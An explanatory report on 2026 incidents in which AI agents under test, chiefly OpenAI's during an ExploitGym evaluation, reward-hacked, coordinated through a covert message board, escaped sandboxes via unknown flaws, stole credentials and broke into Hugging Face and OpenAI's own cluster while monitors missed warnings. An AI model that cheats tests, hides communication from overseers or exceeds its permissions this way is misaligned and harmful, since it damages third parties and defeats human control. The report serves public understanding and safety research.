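# The rogue AI-agent cyberattacks and sandbox escapes behind Geoffrey Hinton's November 2026 warning

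## What did Geoffrey Hinton say, and which episodes did he mean?

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, though nobody had told them to attack it. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. By the end of September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed cases in which their models got into outside organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had disclosed another case, in which a model being tested deceived real people. In November Geoffrey Hinton pointed to hacking of this kind when he predicted an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl before the end of 2027. News outlets from Denmark to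 China repeated his prediction.

Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible. Today's language models are built on this technique. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company (Fortune, 2023).

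### The interview

Hinton told the Guardian, in an interview published on 3 November 2026, that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (quoted on the technology site Futurism in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, Landymore, 2026). He added that this might be enough to make people really pay attention. He was using Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine, to mean a disaster too large for governments to ignore. The disaster he described was an AI-powered attack on systems that a whole country depends on.

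Press accounts differ over how the disaster would unfold. Hinton is quoted as saying that an attack on a power system "causes a massive brownout", a partial loss of electricity short of a full blackout. In Landymore's account, the brownout then takes down the world financial system, or power grids, for an extended period. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) instead gives two separate scenarios: a grid attack, and some other event that disables the financial system for a week. Reports in Chinese, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿：今明两年就有可能发生人工智能领域的切尔诺贝利事故* (2026), Greek, Newpost.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί* (2026), and Danish, Madsen's *AI-godfather slår alarm* (2026), also join the two with an "or". The reading with two alternatives therefore has better support, and it makes the prediction easier to fulfil, since either event alone would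 count.

Hinton expected society to survive the shock. "We could recover from it," he said. He was interested in its effect on those in power, who would "sit up and take notice". When asked whom he meant, he specified world leaders other than Trump. International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026) and TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* both led with the argument that governments may not impose serious controls until something serious has gone wrong. Hinton was therefore forecasting both an attack and a political response to it, and the attack could happen without the response.

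It is less clear who he thinks would carry out the attack. Landymore describes AI systems doing so either on their own or under the direction of "nefarious actors". 快科技's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026) told Chinese readers that Hinton meant hackers exploiting AI, not a revolt by the machines, while Newpost.gr attributed the danger to AI platforms operating out of control. These are all the reporters' own interpretations. Hinton's September interview with the *Atlantic* is a better guide, and he evidently worries about both malicious people and AI acting on its own. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he named Vladimir Putin there as someone who might give an AI a malign goal, then added that a system could arrive at harmful subgoals with no bad actor involved.

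Hinton compared recent AI hacking to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down. The accident became a lasting warning about nuclear power. It is also unclear exactly which events he was comparing to it. According to Madsen, IT之家 and 快科技, he meant the break-in at Hugging Face. Newpost.gr and EconoTimes report that he compared "incidents", in the plural, to Three Mile Island, and Newpost.gr adds that he described them as a warning shot. All five paraphrase him here, so their reports don't establish the exact scope of his comparison.

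Landymore describes a still wider set of incidents, writing that Hinton pointed to recent "hacking sprees" in which models from companies like OpenAI broke out of their sandboxes and attacked, or tampered with, government and corporate systems. (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent from affecting anything outside it.) This is Landymore's summary, and none of these accounts quotes Hinton listing the individual cases. Hugging Face is the only episode that the press links to him by name in the November interview. This report also covers the intrusions by other OpenAI agents, and by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, because they fit Landymore's description and because two of the other accounts also say Hinton spoke of several incidents.

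The rest of the interview was less bleak than the headlines. Hinton told the Guardian that he was not a "doomer" and that AI could bring "radical abundance", though he also thought humanity might have been better off never developing it. He expected people to learn within a decade, perhaps sooner, whether they could manage the risks. He accused Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of understanding the dangers but putting money first. According to IT之家's summary, he wanted compulsory testing of the most advanced models, evaluation by independent bodies, and shared standards across governments.

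### What he said before and after

Hinton had been speaking about rogue agents since the summer. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 5 August, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, he told CNN that systems would show more complex intentions and more ability to escape control as they became smarter. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents in July, the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed its own the day before he spoke, and Meta's disclosure came out the same day. He found the incidents "somewhat scary" and expected "lots of nasty cyberattacks". So he was already reacting to a group of cases three months before the Guardian interview, which gives some support to the accounts that use the plural.

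At Ai4 he also explained why he expected attackers to do well even if defenders have more resources, saying that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. He gave no dates. He said the future was "very uncertain" and that nobody "really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist on the same panel, objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", though Egan reports that she was just as impatient with utopian talk.

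On 16 September Hinton addressed a closed briefing for US senators, and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In the *Atlantic* interview the following week, he used the Hugging Face case to explain what worried him. The agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and he said they also worked out how to collaborate and how to hide what they had done from the researchers. He said present systems mainly aim "to achieve whatever goal you give them", without regard for people's well-being. Ma also reports Hinton's view that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, with independent evaluators testing models much as drug regulators demand proof of safety.

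Hinton returned to the drug comparison in a podcast interview on 6 October. He said there were perhaps one or two years left to prepare, and that AI development would not stop (虎嗅网, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). On 16 October, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October, he urged developers to build systems that would keep caring about people even if they could one day rewrite their own code.

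After the Guardian interview, Hinton spoke to Britain's Channel 4 News, which published *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) on 20 November. Kennedy asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that." He said that a superintelligent system "could easily get rid of us" if it saw people as an obstacle to its goals. This fits poorly with Newpost.gr's report that Hinton does not expect AI to kill everyone in the manner of a film villain, but it is consistent with the estimate Egan reports from earlier years, a 10% to 20% chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity. Kennedy also places him in the "slow it down, fast" camp, but that is her own label and is hard to reconcile with his steering wheel comparison.

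Hinton's underlying argument barely changed from August to November. He argued that more capable systems will be harder to control, that a system pursuing a goal may treat people or rules as obstacles, and that companies should not be the only judges of whether their products are safe. In August he would not say when the worst would happen, but in November he put it at most fourteen months away. The accounts of the interview give no calculation behind that figure.

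### The terms

The phrase "broke out of their sandboxes" covers two different kinds of failure. In a sandbox escape, an agent defeats the controls that isolate it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox software. In the other kind, the agent uses an internet connection that the testers left open by mistake or, sometimes, granted on purpose. CNN described both the OpenAI and the Anthropic models as having escaped. But Anthropic (September 2026), in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", said that in its own cases the models had been told they were in a simulation, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. An agent may do just as much harm either way, but only an escape shows that it could get past a working barrier.

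Most of these episodes began in a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Developers run such tests before releasing a model to learn how much it would help a criminal. The tester sets up a target with a known weakness, gives the agent a command line and an objective, and records whether it succeeds. Many evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, a format that human hackers have long used for training and competition. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on the target system, and an agent that retrieves it passes. The flag serves as proof of a break-in because, in principle, the agent can't get it any other way. If another way exists, the scoring usually doesn't detect the difference.

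For these exercises, testers often switch off a model's cyber safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit hacking by a released model. If the safeguards stay on and the model fails a task, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or declined to use it. Safeguards can also fail, since users find ways to get around them and a thief who stole the model could remove them. A developer who wants to know the worst case therefore has to test the model without them. The risk is that a capable model is then following instructions to hack, with little except the sandbox separating it from outside computers.

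Two further terms describe how an intruder, human or program, gets in. A credential is a password, token or key that gives access to an account or system. Someone who holds a valid credential may not need to break anything, since the system treats them as a legitimate user. An attacker who finds credentials in files or code on one machine can use them to reach others. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the maker does not know about when somebody exploits it. The maker has had zero days to fix it, so even an organisation that installs every update remains exposed.

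Finally, rogue actions differ from human-directed attacks. A rogue action is something harmful or unauthorised that an agent does without any person telling it to. In a human-directed attack, people choose the target and use AI agents for some or most of the work. The attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation was rogue even though people had told the agents to hack something, because the instruction covered only the test's own targets and the agents chose a real victim unprompted. Better isolation and training might prevent rogue actions, but would do little to stop a criminal who has a capable model and a list of targets. Hinton's scenario includes both, so the campaigns in which people have used AI agents to hack belong beside the laboratory cases.

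### The episodes by date

The list gives the date each case became public, except for the first entry, which gives the month of the attack. The dates come from Egan and Ma, Anthropic's September assessment and, for the Google case, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (The Indian Express, September 2026).

- July 2026: hundreds of OpenAI agents, acting in coordination, attack Hugging Face during a test.
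- 30 July 2026: Anthropic begins to disclose break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests, four in all by 9 September.
- 4 August 2026: the UK AI Security Institute reveals that an Anthropic model on test used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.
- 5 August 2026: Meta discloses that one of its agents hacked another organisation's systems.
- September 2026: Google confirms that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.
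- 25 September 2026: OpenAI discloses further hacks by its agents, some of them after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack.

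## How did OpenAI's agents get from a test into Hugging Face's systems?

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models, datasets and small applications in "a vast, open repository" (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open the file and read part of it so that visitors can preview the contents without downloading them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems through this preview feature. They had gone there because they inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test they were taking.

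The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Each task gives an agent a reported flaw to turn into a working attack. Academics from four institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, published it in May 2026, as the programmer Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 157 of the tasks. OpenAI ran the test on its own machines with its cyber safeguards off, and the academics had no part in setting up the sandbox.

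OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account of what followed. It begins two months before the attack, with agents assigned tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's research agents run in containers, sandboxes that each serve one task. The agents often need to install software, and OpenAI did not want them fetching it from the open internet. It therefore ran an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched software from outside and kept copies for the agents. Some tasks also allowed limited web access through a separate, controlled channel. The package service was connected to both the agents and the internet, and many agents shared a single credential for it.

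On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that it could not do because it needed files from Google Drive and had no internet access. OpenAI says it had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the files, which failed but left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the service as a message board. OpenAI had given them a credential that let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI also lists a file that agents wrote to the service on 20 April, so the practice may have begun before the spreadsheet task.

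The search for the protein file reached Hugging Face almost at once. On 13 May, one of the agents looking for the file had permission to use the web. It reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's access token that was already public.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the package service that let them reach the internet through it, partly thanks to information on the message board. On the same day, more than six weeks before the July attack, other agents used the controlled web channel to find six exposed Hugging Face tokens belonging to other people. The agents used these tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there that relayed web requests. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July attack, and the agents were doing unrelated work.

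Around this time an internal OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it, but the board stayed up. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 11 June the company began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that had access to the package service and could benefit from what earlier models had written there. Willison took his dates from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as an internal research model, not intended for release, that the company had trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

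On 26 June, during an ExploitGym run, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to turn their ordinary credential into an administrator's, and then created administrator accounts of their own. Over the following week they installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service itself. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

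The agents eventually overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. When responders looked into the outage the next day, they found an unauthorised account and the add-ons. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog. On 6 July it started a rebuilt version, with the known weak points blocked and the shared credential withdrawn from new work. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

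OpenAI says that when testing restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier. The leaders treated the outage as an ordinary break-in and closed the holes they had found, and the agents kept looking for others.

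Press accounts have simplified this a little. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's account puts the late-May sighting and the decision not to stop an evaluation a month apart. OpenAI also admits less than the headline suggests, saying that with hindsight some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The difference may not matter much in practice. The agents' message board and their route to the internet both ran through the package service, so cutting them off from it in May or June would probably have prevented the July attack.

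### Out of the sandbox, 8 to 10 July

The agents' first success on 8 July was a visit to a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt package service. They organised this second message board better than the first. They sorted messages into categories, addressed them to particular agents, shared tools and files, and had a procedure for when their actions clashed. By the end of the day, some were posting requests for test material on Hugging Face.

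On 9 July two agents, working independently, gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got round the controls by exploiting further weaknesses in the package service. This was a sandbox escape in the strict sense, because the agent used a zero-day to defeat a barrier that had stopped its first attempt.

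Outside, the agents found a public application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for CyberGym, another hacking test. The application was designed to execute code that people submitted to it. Agents took full control of its container on 9 July and ran the rest of the campaign from there. OpenAI says the application required no authentication, while Willison's timeline mentions a weak access key. Either way, the weakness was in the customer's application. Modal has confirmed that its own "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way."

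The same day, agents found login details for an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The details were in a public archive of leaked text. The agents used the account until 13 July to store data, credentials and attack tools. OpenAI has found no evidence that Organization 1 was affected beyond the use of that account, and it has not explained why it withholds the company's name.

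On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on the message board, where agents in other test runs could get them. The agents now had access to other people's accounts but had not yet broken into Hugging Face's servers.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

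The break-in itself started early on Saturday 11 July. An agent uploaded a dataset it had designed to make Hugging Face's server return some of its internal files. This worked at 04:38 UTC, and the files included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, the live systems that serve its users. Within half an hour the credentials were on the message board, although the agent had not yet run any command of its own on the server.

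That came in the afternoon, through a second weakness in the same dataset-processing system. One agent found that the weakness would let it run commands, but went no further. Soon afterwards, at 16:07 UTC, another agent used it to run the first command that OpenAI has been able to confirm on a Hugging Face machine.

Hugging Face divides this processing among many workers, programs that each handle a share of the jobs. The workers run in clusters, pools of machines that software manages together. Control of one worker therefore gives an intruder access to only a small part of one cluster. On Saturday evening, an agent built a tool for directing many compromised workers remotely. The tool passed instructions and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face instead of a direct connection. By the end, agents had run code on 41 production workers.

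The agents also gained higher levels of access. One used a worker to take full control of the machine that worker ran on. Shortly before midnight, the agents obtained a credential for the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. An agent could use it to list about 54 destinations and look through a cluster's contents as an administrator would. Early on Sunday, agents started highly privileged programs of their own in two other connected clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

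No single agent did all of this. Some agents read secret credentials and left them in public storage, and others later downloaded and decrypted them. One test run read the results that compromised workers had sent back, but never accessed the workers themselves. A few of the agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, with reduced safeguards. One of these got code running on another worker but could not get much beyond it because Hugging Face's access rules blocked its requests. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to the internal research model.

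On Sunday the agents copied what they had apparently come for, a 16-megabyte private archive of CyberGym material and then a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The larger file reached OpenAI's research environment that evening. The agents went on to gather credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, production databases, code repositories, internal messaging and private network, along with dozens of keys for outside services. Late that night they added the machine at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. This got them past the protections around the company's source code, which they downloaded early on Monday 13 July. OpenAI says they downloaded four private code repositories in all.

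Also on Monday, agents used a stolen key to alter a private repository and propose a change to its code. This triggered Hugging Face's automated checks, which ran a small program for the agents. This is perhaps the most worrying step of the campaign, because an attacker who can slip changes into a company's software may reach everyone who uses it. The proposal was closed without becoming part of any release, but OpenAI does not say whether an agent or a person closed it.

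### How large it was, and what it damaged

Hugging Face's online replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, shows 17,613 actions by the attacker between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. About 44% of the actions therefore took place on Saturday 11 July, when the agents broke in and spread.

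Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence largely from logs it recovered from the agents' base at Modal while fighting the intrusion, so the number covers only what the company could recover and leaves out most of what the agents did inside OpenAI. The sequence also starts about six hours before the first code execution at Modal in OpenAI's chronology, probably because Hugging Face included the agents' submissions to the application as well as the commands they ran there.

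Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face engineers who wrote up the attack, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that whenever it issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without running it. This restraint limited the damage. But Hinton's point about the attacker's advantage still applies, because only a small share of the thousands of steps had to work for the agent to reach several clusters.

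The harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been narrow. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed customer content in five datasets, all with names and files that suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some technical records of search queries. The company found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or software packages.

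*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that these findings are limited to the evidence investigators had. Data could have left Hugging Face's systems even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying. The breach was serious for Hugging Face either way, because the agents had administrator-level access, its source code, and credentials for most of the services a company runs on.

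### The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster

While some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others were attacking OpenAI. The company treats the attacks on itself as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, although both involved the same message board and the account at Organization 1.

It began on 9 July, when an agent tried to win its test by tampering with the target. The agent got the package service to replace a trusted CyberGym program with one under the agent's control, so that the target machine might load it. The swap succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the planted program. On 13 July agents took over the package service a second time, through another unknown flaw. They stole the key that the service uses to sign administrators' credentials, which let them create new credentials at any time.

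Six days later, on 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw in Linux to break out of the container that held the package service and take control of the machine it ran on. From there they spread through the research environment and gained administrator access to the whole cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points to the cluster that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

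In a separate test run that day, agents built on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to make themselves administrators again. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned model, but its later training was different. Agents could use what the earlier ones had left behind even if those were no longer running. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

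At 17:34 UTC on 19 July, during the takeover, an agent captured a flag by solving a challenge as intended. Three minutes later, OpenAI's responders began shutting down the runs.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face's own security software caught the attack, using language models that sift the company's alerts and connected several ambiguous signals into evidence of a break-in. But according to the security company Anzenna, the system failed to raise the alert's priority and never called the staff on duty. Hugging Face appears to concede this in its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which lists among its improvements that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Most of the spread had taken place over a weekend, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July.

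Hugging Face then had to work out what thousands of commands had done. It first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The agents that carried out the attack had been running without such filters. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly published weights, which it could run on its own machines without sending stolen credentials outside the company. The model helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally expect. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures, but recommended that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before they need one.

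Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible. In its notice on 16 July, it said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish and that the model behind it was still unknown. Hugging Face thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without any. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified.

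### How OpenAI found out that it was responsible

OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Its technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but Willison's timeline puts it on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet blocked the agents or their message board.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity connected with the package service. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and stopped the test runs that evening. Overnight they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages. Nobody had yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster had triggered the alert, so without that takeover OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn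 of the attack on Hugging Face.

The link emerged on 20 July, almost by accident, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems, and that its investigation had turned up both the Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed that address. By then, the agents had first got into Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, stressed that OpenAI's employees had been unaware of the attack for several days.

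OpenAI disclosed the episode on 21 July. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that was "even more capable". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the laboratory. One of his readers replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent and that the case looked more like recklessness.

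The July statement left out a good deal, and AI executives pressed for more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026), and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published first, on 27 July, with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed reconstruction of the attack on its side. A day later, Willison (2026) noted that the package service had been confirmed as JFrog's and that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in it. OpenAI gave its Black Hat talk on 5 August and published its full report three weeks later.

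### What the first accounts got wrong

In its first notice, Hugging Face reported "tens of thousands" of automated actions, a phrase Fortune (2026) repeated on 22 July. The notice also mentioned a log of more than 17,000 events, and the later count of about 17,600 supports that lower figure. Hugging Face corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. The campaign took four and a half days, but the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half of them.

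The reported number of agents changed more. Hugging Face's July reconstruction referred throughout its summary to "the agent", as if a single program had run the campaign. Hugging Face could see only the activity that reached its own systems, where many agents working through one rented machine would look much like one. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number at roughly 700, based on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an AI testing organisation, carried out that investigation with a contractor for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

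The Black Hat talk and the August report also moved the start of the story back to May, with the notes in the package service and the alerts that had not stopped the tests. In July, it had appeared to begin with an escape during that month's tests. The earlier date changes how one judges OpenAI's part. A first escape through an unknown flaw would have been at least partly bad luck, but OpenAI had already seen its agents get out through the same service.

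OpenAI also revised its view of the cause. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first understood the episode mainly as a security problem, because the agents had broken into a platform. OpenAI now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and calls it the most severe activity of its kind it has found in its models so far.

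## Why did the agents attack when nobody had told them to?

The agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get a passing score on a test. To pass, each agent had to attack a particular program on a test machine through a particular flaw, and it was warned in the prompt that any other method would count as a failure. The required method could not work for many of the agents, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI and the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research agree on this but differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face.

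OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the company's technical report, lists four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The first two help explain why individual agents started cheating, and the last two help explain how hundreds of them ended up attacking the same company.

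### Cheating that training had rewarded

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It arises from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. A grader that checks only the result rewards a successful cheat as much as honest work. OpenAI illustrates this with a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which a program learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

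After the attack, OpenAI searched its training records and found that the models involved had been cheating in more elaborate ways. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and observe the outputs. It found a weakness in the setup, reached the hidden copy and submitted it as its own work. It questioned whether the rules allowed this, then reasoned, "We just need solve. Fine." The cheat earned a high score, so training reinforced it.

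Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a specified time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had excessive privileges, and took full control of the machine to change the time. This also earned a reward. Neither task was a hacking exercise, but in both the model learned that breaking into the system around a task can earn a reward when the ordinary tools aren't enough. In July, agents did this on a much larger scale.

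OpenAI found that cheating and this sort of probing became more common over training runs that contributed to the internal research model. The trend supports OpenAI's explanation but does not prove that rewarded cheating caused the attack. A stronger test would be an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR wants independent investigations to include such tests and to search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigation of this attack did not cover training, so the explanation of where the behaviour came from relies on OpenAI's own review.

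### Tasks with no solution

Some of ExploitGym's flaws do not allow a working attack, and it can be very hard to tell which. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ExploitGym* that some of their tasks may be impossible, since they do not have a proven solution for every one. METR reports their estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the assigned flaw.

OpenAI checked its own results and found that before the incident, none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. On average, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed no more than about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

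The estimate from Wang and colleagues implies 270 to 360 impossible tasks, well above OpenAI's 198, probably because an agent can often get the flag through another flaw in the same program. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them. A few agents decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for entirely new ones. So by May 2026 researchers had already seen models abandon the assigned method when it looked unworkable, though these models were still attacking the program they had been given.

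Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable, and they solved only 7 and 12 tasks respectively. When the researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview, the top scorer, six hours instead of the standard two, it was still finding new solutions well past the two-hour mark. OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be persistent, which helps on this test and in much of the work that customers want from agents. The company says its agents "rarely 'gave up'" on an ExploitGym task, and it describes the unsolved tasks as lacking "a safe exit".

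OpenAI also varied how much reasoning each agent could do, giving some far more than its customers can get, to find the upper limit of the models' skill. The share of agents that took part in the message board rose with reasoning effort. Some of that rise must come from opportunity, since an agent that runs for days has more chances to find the board and an agent that solves its task early stops looking. But OpenAI also saw some agents turn to riskier methods as they reasoned for longer, which opportunity alone does not explain.

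### The outside investigation

Much of what is public about the agents' reasoning comes from three outsiders who spent six days at OpenAI between 30 July and 16 August: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files.

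Three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They spot-checked its work but could not rule out that it had misled them. Most of the investigation's counts are therefore estimates, and its anecdotes may present the agents too favorably.

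OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. This left out the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. For their first two visits, the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They received a nearly complete set only for the last visit, ten days before publication. They could not question the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

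OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings but admits that some of its judgement calls took into account the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

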